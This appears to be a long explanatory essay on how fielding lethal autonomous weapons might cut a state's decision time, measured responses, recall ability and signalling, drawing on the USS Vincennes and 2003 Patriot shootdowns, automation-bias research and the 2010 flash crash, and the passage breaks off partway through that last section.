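# How fielding lethal autonomous weapons could limit a state's ability to respond to strategic threats

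## The argument and the concepts it rests on

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces want such weapons because software reacts faster than people do, because a weapon that needs no radio link is hard to jam, and because no one dies when a machine is lost. Since the mid-2010s, a number of strategists and arms-control researchers have argued that, despite these battlefield advantages, a government that uses such weapons may have less time to decide in a crisis, fewer measured responses to choose from and less power to stop what it has started.

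The argument starts from the premise that a state fields autonomous weapons for their speed. To get that speed, its commanders must decide beforehand what the weapons may attack, where, and on what evidence, because having a person approve every shot would slow the weapons down. Those decisions rely on a guess about what the next conflict will look like. If a crisis does not fit that guess, perhaps because the other side is bluffing, a sensor is faulty, or two foreign ministers are an hour from a deal, the weapons still carry out their instructions, and the government must respond to a situation it did not choose.

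The argument depends mainly on states handing decisions over to machines and then being unable to take them back in time. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, gave the usual reason for expecting states to hand them over. As Altmann and Sauer (2017) recount in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Work promised that the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events move too fast for humans to react, as in cyber warfare, but conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider.

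### Five separate losses

Writers on the subject often conflate five distinct losses: time to decide, options for a measured response, the power to recall weapons, the ability to signal intentions, and the ability to tell an accident from an attack.

They discuss the loss of time most. During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems mistook sunlight reflected off clouds, and on another occasion training tapes, for a nuclear attack. Altmann and Sauer point out that officers could double-check and find the errors because ballistic missiles needed 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers needed hours. Weapons that fight at machine speed leave no time for this. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a less direct way that states could lose this time. Leaders who fear that a fast conventional war could defeat them before they have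 thought about their nuclear weapons may adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors indicate an attack but before anything has landed. Or they may adopt pre-delegation, which means giving subordinates or machines authority in advance to use force under stated conditions.

A government can also lose its intermediate responses. In a 2026 study of the India–China border for the Centre for Land Warfare Studies in New Delhi, Arjun Uppal starts from the usual ranking of deterrent measures, from reversible gestures up to punishment. Uppal argues that misleading sensor data could cause a system set to apply the mildest pressure to respond several levels higher. This is conjecture, and no recorded case supports it.

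A state can recall an autonomous weapon only if it can communicate with it. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, observes that militaries design these weapons for places where an enemy has cut the links to headquarters, and that commanders may cut the links themselves to keep hackers out. At the extreme, a state that cannot reach its weapons loses the option of ending hostilities.

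Losing control of weapons also damages signalling. Leys draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's point that coercion needs both a credible threat and a credible assurance that force will stop if the other side complies. A government that cannot call off its weapons cannot honestly give that assurance. Replacing soldiers with robots also makes threats less credible. Soldiers stationed on an ally's soil make a commitment believable because their deaths would be hard to ignore, whereas the loss of robots would not be. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, adds that a signal works only if its audience reads it as the sender meant it, which is difficult when even the engineers cannot explain why a neural network chose one action over another.

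Finally, the other side must decide how to interpret a shot that no person ordered. Investigators might recover a log of the software's reasoning, but Leys notes that the conflict may have begun by then. Engineers cannot simply make the weapon predictable, because an enemy could easily exploit a perfectly predictable weapon.

These losses can occur separately. Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends US Navy ships against missiles, fires too fast for anyone to deliberate, but the ship's crew can switch it off. The American CAPTOR system, a torpedo in a capsule, waits under water until it recognises the sound of an enemy ship. A government has plenty of time to think while the weapon waits, but has difficulty reaching it. Evidence that a weapon reduces the time for deliberation is therefore little help in judging whether it can be recalled.

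### How much human control

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons used almost the definition given above, and most of the literature follows it. Leys describes the more common way of classifying weapons, which Human Rights Watch introduced. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets, and a supervisor can only veto. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or veto attacks. The Pentagon's definition covers the last two categories.

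Remotely piloted aircraft carry no crew, but they are not lethal autonomous weapons because a person chooses each target over a communications link. Software that only advises people is also excluded. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, make the same distinction for decisions about going to war, separating automated self-defence, which could in effect start a conflict by itself, from decision-support systems, which offer predictions or recommendations and leave the final choice to a person. The advice can still mislead people through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

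Levels of human control are harder to distinguish in practice. Uppal's study uses a five-level scale. At the second level, the system lists targets and a person picks one; at the third, the system picks and a person must approve; at the fourth, the person has only a short time to object. An operator who must approve thirty targets in ten minutes is formally at the third level but in practice close to the fourth. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, complain that "human in the loop" now often describes someone who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, objects to using such a scale at all, because one system may automate navigation, target recognition and firing to different degrees, and those degrees may change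 during a single mission.

Altmann and Sauer also distinguish automatic from autonomous weapons. Automatic defences such as Phalanx repeat programmed actions against incoming objects in a fairly orderly setting, whereas autonomous weapons operate for longer, in open and cluttered surroundings, against vehicles, buildings or people. They acknowledge a large grey area between the two. Using this stricter definition, they wrote in 2017 that autonomous weapons were not yet operational. But Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area and dives on radars whose positions were unknown at launch, was already in service and fits the Pentagon's definition. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the official American text within 90 days and a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover the software that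 links sensors to weapons.

### Threats, thresholds and stability

The argument concerns strategic threats, meaning threats to a state's survival, territory, nuclear forces or core alliances. A missile heading for a frigate is a tactical threat, and may well justify having an automatic gun, but it becomes strategic if the response starts a war between nuclear powers.

Escalation theory studies how one becomes the other. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing a threshold. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, pictured it as a ladder. A paper on The Forge, an Australian defence website, reproduces a 1962 version with sixteen rungs. It starts with a disagreement short of crisis and climbs through diplomatic gestures, a show of force, modest mobilisation, acts of violence and limited military confrontations. Local war is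 the twelfth rung, all-out war the fifteenth and the aftermath the sixteenth. Moving up the ladder is called vertical escalation, and spreading the conflict to new places or through proxies is called horizontal escalation.

Schelling and the political scientist Richard Smoke were more interested in limits that both sides recognise without having agreed on them, such as a border or the difference between harassing an aircraft and shooting it down, than in the steps of a ladder. The ladder image suggests that the steps are even and that a state knows which one it is on. In Smoke's account, a small act that crosses a recognised limit is escalation, but a large act that respects it may not be. These limits matter for autonomous weapons because a programmer can encode a distance or a radar signature much more easily than a tacit understanding between two governments.

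Sacks distinguishes two ways a state can cross a limit without wanting a wider war. Escalation is accidental when it follows from an act nobody intended, such as a malfunction, and inadvertent when it follows from an intended act that the other side finds more provocative than expected. An autonomous weapon could cause either, but reliable engineering addresses only the accidental kind, because a patrol that performs exactly as its owner intended can still alarm neighbouring states.

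All this threatens strategic stability, which Horowitz defines as a condition in which two states that both wish to avoid war feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. War remains possible, but only as a deliberate choice. Stability depends mainly on second-strike capability, which means having nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, so that a government need not use them early for fear of losing them.

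### Two meanings of proportionate

A proportionate response, in strategy, matches the provocation in scale, so that it answers without widening the conflict. Lawyers use the word differently. The law on the conduct of war forbids an attack if its planners should expect harm to civilians that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. (The separate law on resorting to force has a proportionality test for self-defence, which comes closer to the strategist's meaning.)

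An attack's legality and its proportionality to a provocation are separate questions. Sinking a warship with two hundred sailors aboard, far from any civilian, may be lawful but far out of proportion to a collision between patrol boats. A small strike on one antenna might be a modest reply to a provocation but unlawful because the antenna stands on a block of flats. So a weapon whose software follows the law of war perfectly could still ruin a government's attempt at a measured response. The software can at least try to estimate how many civilians are near a target, but whether a strike is proportionate to the provocation depends on political context that the weapon has no access to.

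### The time budget

The claim about lost time is easier to examine as a subtraction:

*time to decide = time before the threat takes effect − (time to detect + time to verify + time to pass on orders + time to act)*

Suppose that a warhead will land in 30 minutes, and that detection takes 2 minutes, verification 6, relaying orders 4 and carrying them out 5. These figures are invented for illustration. The steps take 17 minutes in total, which leaves leaders 13 minutes to decide. If the warhead comes from a nearby submarine and lands in 10 minutes, the same steps take 7 minutes more than is available, even with no time for a decision. A government in that position can skip verification or authorise the response in advance. It can also build a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive the attack and retaliate afterwards, so that leaders no longer have to respond before the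 warhead lands.

Automation can lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. In the first example, software that halves verification time gives them 16 minutes instead of 13. An adversary whose weapons arrive sooner leaves them less time. In Altmann and Sauer's worst case, two swarms of armed drones wait close to each other during a crisis. Signals to and from headquarters take up to a few seconds and deliberation takes a few minutes, but the software must react within a split second. No reduction in verification time would leave time for a human to decide.

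Pre-delegation should not be included in the formula, although its advocates sometimes present it as a way to save time. It moves the decision to a date before the crisis, when leaders have plenty of time but much less information. A faster alarm gives leaders more usable time only if they can trust it. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train a missile-warning algorithm on simulated data because there is no large record of nuclear attacks to learn from.

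### How the argument developed

Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, first made the case in a blog post, *Speed kills!*, written as governments met in Geneva for a third round of UN expert talks on autonomous weapons. Their 2017 article is the fullest early statement of the argument. It combines two kinds of instability: an arms race, which they expect because the software is easy to copy and much of the hardware is commercial, and crises in which machines react to machines faster than anyone can intervene. The spiral they fear requires autonomous weapons on both sides, a limit that later writers often omit. They conclude that states should ban the weapons.

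Leys, then a law student at Yale, focused on bargaining rather than speed, using five hypothetical crises to examine how autonomous weapons would affect promises, alliances and blame. The results were mixed, and in some of the crises the weapons made it easier to find a way out. "When Speed Kills" (2019), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, bases its analysis on greater operational speed and less human control over battlefield choices. Those two properties are identified in *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the research centre GovAI's summary of a talk on the article. A 2020 commentary from RAND, the American research organisation, applied these concerns to confrontations between the United States and Russia.

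Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a different mechanism, which starts before any crisis, when a government finds that it can fight without losing its own soldiers. War becomes politically easier at home, rival powers slide more readily into low-intensity conflicts, and some of those conflicts grow. The effect does not depend on faulty software, and it gets worse as the weapons improve. This version fits awkwardly with the others because the government at first gains an option, and loses out only later if the small conflicts become large ones that it cannot control.

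Uppal's study is the most specific, with a named border and two game-theory models. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, a state scores 3 for striking while the other only defends, 2 if both defend, 1 if both strike and 0 for defending against a strike. Striking scores higher whatever the other state does, so both strike and both score 1. The scores alone produce this result and would do so for any weapon; autonomy is only Uppal's reason for thinking that the scores fit.

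In the second game, one state either accepts the status quo, worth 0 to each side, or makes a threat. The other state can then concede and lose 2, or escalate. If it escalates, the first state must either fight, in which case each side loses 1, or back down and lose 2. Working backwards from the final choice shows that a threat ends in war, and Uppal concludes that escalation becomes the default. But with these payoffs, a state that foresees the war would accept the status quo instead of making the threat. The game supports Uppal's conclusion only if a machine makes the opening move without its government deciding to, for instance by sending a swarm across the border, and whether that would happen is the point in dispute.

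The argument has since entered the wider debate about AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite Horowitz's 2019 article on the danger that fast autonomous weapons could knock out command systems and nuclear forces. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats the claim that automated warfare leaves less time for decisions in a crisis, but adds that delegating to AI might make some of those decisions more rational.

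### The contrary thesis

The opposing argument is that autonomy can give a government more room to respond. It addresses four of the five losses, but not the loss of the power to recall weapons, because better software does not restore a cut link to headquarters.

Horowitz argues that software which recognises a missile launch sooner could "buy back time" for leaders and let them reason rather than react. Good algorithms might also prevent some of the fatal mistakes that people make when they are tired, angry or badly trained. States look less likely to hand decisions to machines, because leaders dislike limiting their own options, officers like to control their weapons, and militaries test important systems since they want them to work. Anyone who argues that states will give machines the power to start a war has to explain why they would act against all of these tendencies at once.

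Autonomous weapons may also give a state more options. Uncrewed aircraft or submarines that stay out for months could make a small nuclear force harder to destroy, and a government sure of its second strike can wait before acting. Horowitz raises this possibility for platforms that carry nuclear weapons but doubts that many states would trust them. Sacks points out that revealing a new autonomous weapon in a large exercise shows an adversary that a country's forces have more ways to act. Altmann and Sauer oppose the weapons but report supporters' hope that a machine with no instinct for self-preservation could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. Software can also build in the pause that critics fear losing. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center describes warning systems that suspend an attack when they detect civilians or the markings of a humanitarian site.

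Autonomous weapons might make signals clearer. Sacks imagines a naval blockade by autonomous vessels that attack anything crossing a stated line. If they do so reliably, and the approaching fleet knows it, neither side has to guess at a captain's resolve, and the blockade works as a stable tripwire. If the vessels are unreliable, the threat is a bluff that an adversary may call, and if they are reliable but the adversary doesn't believe it, the fleet may sail on. Sacks therefore recommends testing such weapons openly, although states usually keep new weapons secret.

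Doubt about whether a shot was an accident can also help leaders who want to avoid a war. Leys suggests that they could accept that a weapon malfunctioned, whether or not it did, and back down without losing face. Losing machines also angers the public less than losing crews. The best evidence for this comes from wargames and surveys about remotely piloted drones, where a person still chose the targets, so it is about the effect of removing the crew and doesn't settle the effect of autonomy.

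Horowitz thinks both theses may be right, for different states and at different times. States confident in their second strike have little reason to take risks with automation, and states that fear losing their nuclear forces have more. *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's account of a seminar held there, reports that Horowitz still saw "large risk" for crisis stability in conventional autonomous weapons, because fighting at machine speed can bring defeat as quickly as victory. Timing matters because people's trust in a technology rarely matches its performance. Enthusiasts rely too much on a technology when it is new, and people who remember its early failures may distrust it after it has become good. A government could come close to disaster by relying too much on new warning software and, a decade later, be too wary to use the extra minutes the same software gives it.

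## Defences that must fire within seconds: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot batteries in 2003

Weapons that can fire without a person's approval have been in service for decades, mostly to defend ships and troops against missiles. Crews let them fire automatically because a missile may arrive before a person can decide. A missile detected 25 km from a ship arrives in 100 seconds if it flies at 250 metres a second, roughly an airliner's speed, and in 25 seconds if it flies at 1,000 metres a second.

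Suppose that the radar needs 5 seconds to establish a track, an operator 10 to recognise and report it, an officer 10 to approve a shot, and the weapon 5 to aim and fire (figures invented for illustration). The sequence takes 30 seconds, which leaves 70 to spare against the slower missile but is 5 too long against the faster one. An automatic mode removes the 20 seconds the two people need, so the ship can fire at the faster missile after 10 seconds, with 15 left. The number of missiles also matters. If the same two people must deal with slow missiles one after another, they run out of time at the fifth, because five decisions alone take all 100 seconds available.

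Guns leave the crew less time to decide because they can hit only at short range. If a gun reaches 2 km, a missile travelling at 1 km per second crosses that distance in two seconds, so the crew must decide whether to fire before the missile comes within range. Leys notes that sailors can therefore set the Phalanx gun to fire by itself. This saves 20 seconds, but an operator might have used that time to notice that the object is an airliner.

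### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that can track many aircraft at once. The fullest record is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), for which Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. It is the US military's account of its own conduct, and the investigators did not have the airliner's flight recorder.

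The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake the year before, and Washington had since told its captains they could fire before being fired on. Intelligence reports had warned of Iranian action around the Fourth of July. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, where civilian and military aircraft shared a runway. When the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, the Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for four minutes.

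| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | A new track 47 nautical miles away, sending the civilian code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first warning, on a military distress frequency |
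| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only the civilian code | The supervisor reads a military code on a separate device and reports a possible F-14; one of the ship's guns jams |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the regional commander that it will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that the aircraft may be a commercial flight, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge it |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain lets the 20-mile mark pass without firing |
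| 06:53 | 16 miles and 11,230 feet, then 14 miles and 12,000 feet | The captain's air-warfare adviser hears repeated reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles and 12,950 feet at launch; 8 miles and 13,500 feet at impact | The captain turns the firing key |

The report of an F-14 came from a mistake that the equipment made easy. Aircraft answer radio challenges with identification codes, and only military aircraft use one set of these codes. The supervisor's device picked up answers from a set distance, and he had to move that window by hand to follow an aircraft. He left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the device probably picked up the code of a military aircraft parked at the airfield. Aegis's main computer never attached the military code to the airliner.

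The reported descent is harder to explain, because the airliner climbed throughout and the consoles showed it climbing. The petty officer who reported the descent may have read out the shrinking distance as if it were the altitude. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone already sure of an attack unconsciously distorts new data to fit that belief. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so anyone who wanted to check had to read the figures on a small console display and compare them over time. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the wreck passed through 33 seconds after the missile struck.

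A person fired the missiles that hit the airliner, after Captain Will Rogers made the decision. The regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, agreed on condition that the ship first warn the aircraft, but he had no live data link to check what the ship told him. According to the inquiry, Rogers made his decision three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the threat, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats. The ship's two Phalanx guns were designed to be able to fire by themselves, but neither did, because one was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with its "hold fire" setting on.

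Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much a single error had mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal" and censured the adviser who had passed it on without checking his own console. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any single report had been decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have been an unidentified contact closing on a ship in combat, and the captain could not safely have let it come much nearer than 10 miles. The defence secretary sided with Crowe and withdrew the censure.

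The inquiry into the shootdown contradicts The Forge, which presents it as an identification error by an automated system. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, its data were accurate, and Fogarty concluded that a captain relying on those data alone might not have fired. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft, and her captain judged it harmless, though his decision was easier because it was not heading for his ship. The Vincennes's equipment was partly to blame, because of its displays and a listening device that did not follow its target. The case is evidence that people under time pressure make fatal mistakes even with good data, and supporters of automation could cite it as readily as critics.

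### The Patriot batteries

The Patriot missile system, which the US Army uses against both missiles and aircraft, can fire by itself. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, an arrangement known as having a human on the loop. The designers adapted automatic mode from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence system of the 1970s that was meant to intercept a salvo of Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft, and the Army first instructed units to leave automatic mode off. That changed in 1991, when Iraqi Scud missiles proved too fast for operators to authorise each shot.

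During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's flight path as it began its descent matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide. They sent an electronic challenge, got no reply, and fired in self-defence. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

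The first error was in the software, which people had programmed with broad criteria covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although they could have narrowed these to the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because of a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning. A second, simpler identification code might have saved the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by a radio relay through another unit. The British inquiry calls this operation "autonomous" because the battery was isolated, but the crew launched the missile themselves. They had followed their rules, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also reached this conclusion.

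Automation played a larger part in the second case. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any missile was launched. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, Hawley writes, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the software fired the first available launcher. The missile searched for its target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

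Nobody in this account decided to shoot. The false track was a machine error, and the order was a human error made more likely by a clumsy safeguard, in which the same command both prepared the launchers and released them. Central Command's summary, in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, instead says that a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and a command centre then repeated the mistake. An Army board blamed the directing officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this unfair, because the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do.

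In a third incident, on 24 March, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The pilot had mistaken the radar for an enemy's.

Patriot's error rate can be measured per coalition sortie or per engagement. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition sorties during the 30 days of the campaign and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. But it made only 11 engagements, so 18 per cent of them were against friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired only one missile, the same two mistakes would have made up two of three engagements. A crew looking at an alarm needs the rate per engagement, which depends on how rare real attacks are as well as on how good the software is.

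The board recommended giving operators more control. The Army changed its procedures and began training crews to question the software, but Hawley reports that similar errors still turned up in later tests when events did not follow the script. Such errors also occur with other systems. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the cruiser USS Gettysburg, of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Central Command called it an apparent case of friendly fire. Both aviators ejected safely.

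### Automation bias

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado showed automation bias when they believed the symbol on their screen. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment. Students flew a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and told them what to do. The researchers told these students the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong.

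On six occasions the aid failed to announce a problem. Students with the aid caught 59 per cent of these problems, and students without it caught 97 per cent. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. So a good but imperfect aid made people worse at noticing the problems it missed, and led them into mistakes they could have avoided by checking the gauges. The students had little at stake and no weapon to fire, so the percentages do not apply to a missile crew.

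Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to air defence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, gave some of them advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and let them change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, and a military crew's training may matter more than its general knowledge of AI.

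The crews' training could be the larger problem. The British inquiry found that the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so a crew that accepted the software's classification was following instructions as well as a natural tendency. Boredom makes it harder to question the software. The general in charge of the Army's air defence school described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules on human control. People do sometimes overrule a machine, as a Soviet officer did in 1983 when a satellite system wrongly reported American missiles.

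The crew of the Vincennes, by contrast, trusted one another's spoken reports over the computer's figures. The adviser whom Crist censured testified that the data had meant nothing to him because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable. A general instruction to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped aboard the Vincennes, where relying more on the computer might have saved the airliner.

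### Accident or attack

After a mistaken shot, a government must find out what its own forces did before it can explain their actions. At 07:19 GMT on 3 July 1988, 25 minutes after firing, the Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14, and the regional headquarters passed this on as a confirmed kill. The headquarters' 14:45 report still described the aircraft as a probable F-14, but noted that an Iranian airliner was overdue in Dubai. The data tapes left the ship on 5 July, and analysts in Virginia sent their first results on 8 July. If Iran had struck back on the afternoon of 3 July, Washington would have had to respond with a false account of what its own ship had done.

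The United States eventually established from the Aegis tapes that the airliner had been climbing in its assigned corridor, contrary to the crew's testimony. Critics of automation seldom mention this advantage of automated records. But the evidence came from the accused party, and it did not settle for Iran whether the attack was intentional. Iranian leaders called the shootdown deliberate, and The Forge reports that Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. The official American response gave them little reason to change their minds. Crowe's review put the principal responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle, and the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the White House blamed the war between Iran and Iraq. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $62 million,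 according to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*.

The Forge counts this as escalation, but Iran made no open military reply and accepted a UN ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later. Some historians think Iranian leaders saw the shootdown as a sign that the United States was about to join the war against them, which helped persuade them to stop fighting. If so, mistaking an accident for a threat helped shorten the war. The same mistake could have led a stronger or less exhausted government to keep fighting.

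Leys imagines a case in which a claim of malfunction calms a crisis. A Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying prominent politicians, inside Turkey's airspace. Moscow says the battery's autonomous targeting may have failed, a claim nobody can check. Turkey demands military action from the United States, its NATO ally. Washington, which does not want to fight Russia, can reply that nobody is to blame for an accident, so it has neither a duty nor a right to use force. It can propose inspections or a withdrawal of the batteries instead.

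The excuse works here because the United States wants to believe it, or at least to act as if it did, but Turkey might not. Leys concedes that leaders may hold the weapon's owner responsible anyway, or retaliate to protect their credibility. The real cases suggest that trust between the governments matters a lot. Britain accepted that the downing of the Tornado was an accident, and its inquiry thanked the US Army for sharing witness statements. Iran had been fighting American forces in 1988 and had no such access. The comparison is rough, since one shootdown killed two airmen and the other killed 290 civilians. A state that deliberately attacked with an autonomous weapon could also claim a malfunction, so the claim alone gives the victim very little evidence of what happened.

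### Interceptions and the pressure to retaliate

Automated defences can also give a government time. If they intercept an attack within seconds, before it kills anyone, ministers face less pressure for revenge and can take days to decide on a response. Supporters of this view usually cite Iron Dome, the Israeli defence against short-range rockets. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, so the crew can ignore those heading for open ground and save interceptors for the rest.

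In November 2012 Israel bombed Gaza for eight days and then accepted a ceasefire without sending in ground troops, a decision many commentators partly credited to its Iron Dome rocket defence. In July 2014 Israel had more batteries and again stopped most of the rockets aimed at towns, but it invaded in the second week. Its stated reason was tunnels under the border, which Iron Dome cannot stop. Iron Dome may have made restraint easier in both years, but it did not determine whether Israel invaded.

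The exchanges between Israel and Iran in 2024 fit the argument better. In April Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel, the United States and several partners stopped nearly all of them, mostly with fighter aircraft and longer-range interceptors. President Biden urged Israel to treat the defence as a victory, and Israel retaliated only on a small scale. In October Iran fired nearly 200 ballistic missiles, more of them got through, and Israel retaliated more heavily. But this was Iran's second attack, and by then Israel was also fighting in Lebanon, so better interception is only one possible reason for the milder response in April.

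Successful interception can also leave the motive for retaliation intact. In February 2018 Israel destroyed an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. No Israeli had died, but The Forge recounts that Israeli leaders thought the interception too weak a deterrent and bombed the base that had launched the drone. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel widened its strikes. A government may retaliate to deter the next attack even if the last one hurt nobody, and effective defences may make it more willing to accept the risks of retaliating.

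Defences can also give commanders more time, but geography limits how much. Crowe noted that Aegis's long-range radar normally gives a crew extra time to gather information and think. In the Gulf, most of that advantage disappeared because an airfield was 47 miles away. A longer-range radar could not have helped, because the airliner was on the ground until seven minutes before the missiles hit it.

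The 2003 campaign is the clearest evidence of what such defences can prevent. The Defense Science Board judged eight of Patriot's nine engagements of Iraqi missiles successful and the ninth probably so, and none of those missiles caused any damage or deaths. The coalition was already invading, so these results can't show whether such defences help a state exercise restraint, but they do show what commanders stood to lose by switching the system off. Commanders came close to doing that after Patriot shot down the F/A-18, when the US Air Force, which controlled the batteries' operations, forbade them to fire even in self-defence without its specific approval. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to obtain that approval, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war, though Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles.

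## Machines reacting to machines: the 2010 stock market crash and a 2020 wargame

The automated defences of 1988 and 2003 reacted to aircraft, incoming missiles and false radar tracks, but none faced an automated weapon that was reacting to it. Altmann and Sauer's spiral requires autonomous forces on both sides. There is no clear case of this in any recorded war, so writers on the subject usually take an example from the stock market.

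On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in a few minutes and soon regained most of the loss. Traders call this the flash crash. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it. They published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days later and released the final version on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

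### How the crash unfolded

Worries about European government debt had already unsettled the markets that day. At 2.32 pm in New York, a mutual fund began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

The fund used an algorithm that, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule works well only if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post that reprints the regulators' summary, compares this sale with one of the same size that the fund had made within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took price and time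 into account. The first 75,000 contracts of the earlier sale took more than five hours, whereas the sale on 6 May took 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding anything for long, were among the first buyers. Sixteen such accounts did almost a third of the day's trading in E-minis, yet together they rarely held more than about 3,000 contracts. The traders soon had as many contracts as they wanted and began to sell too. Each resale added to the trading volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster.

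The price fell by about 3 per cent between 2.41 and 2.44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200, according to the regulators' findings reported in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

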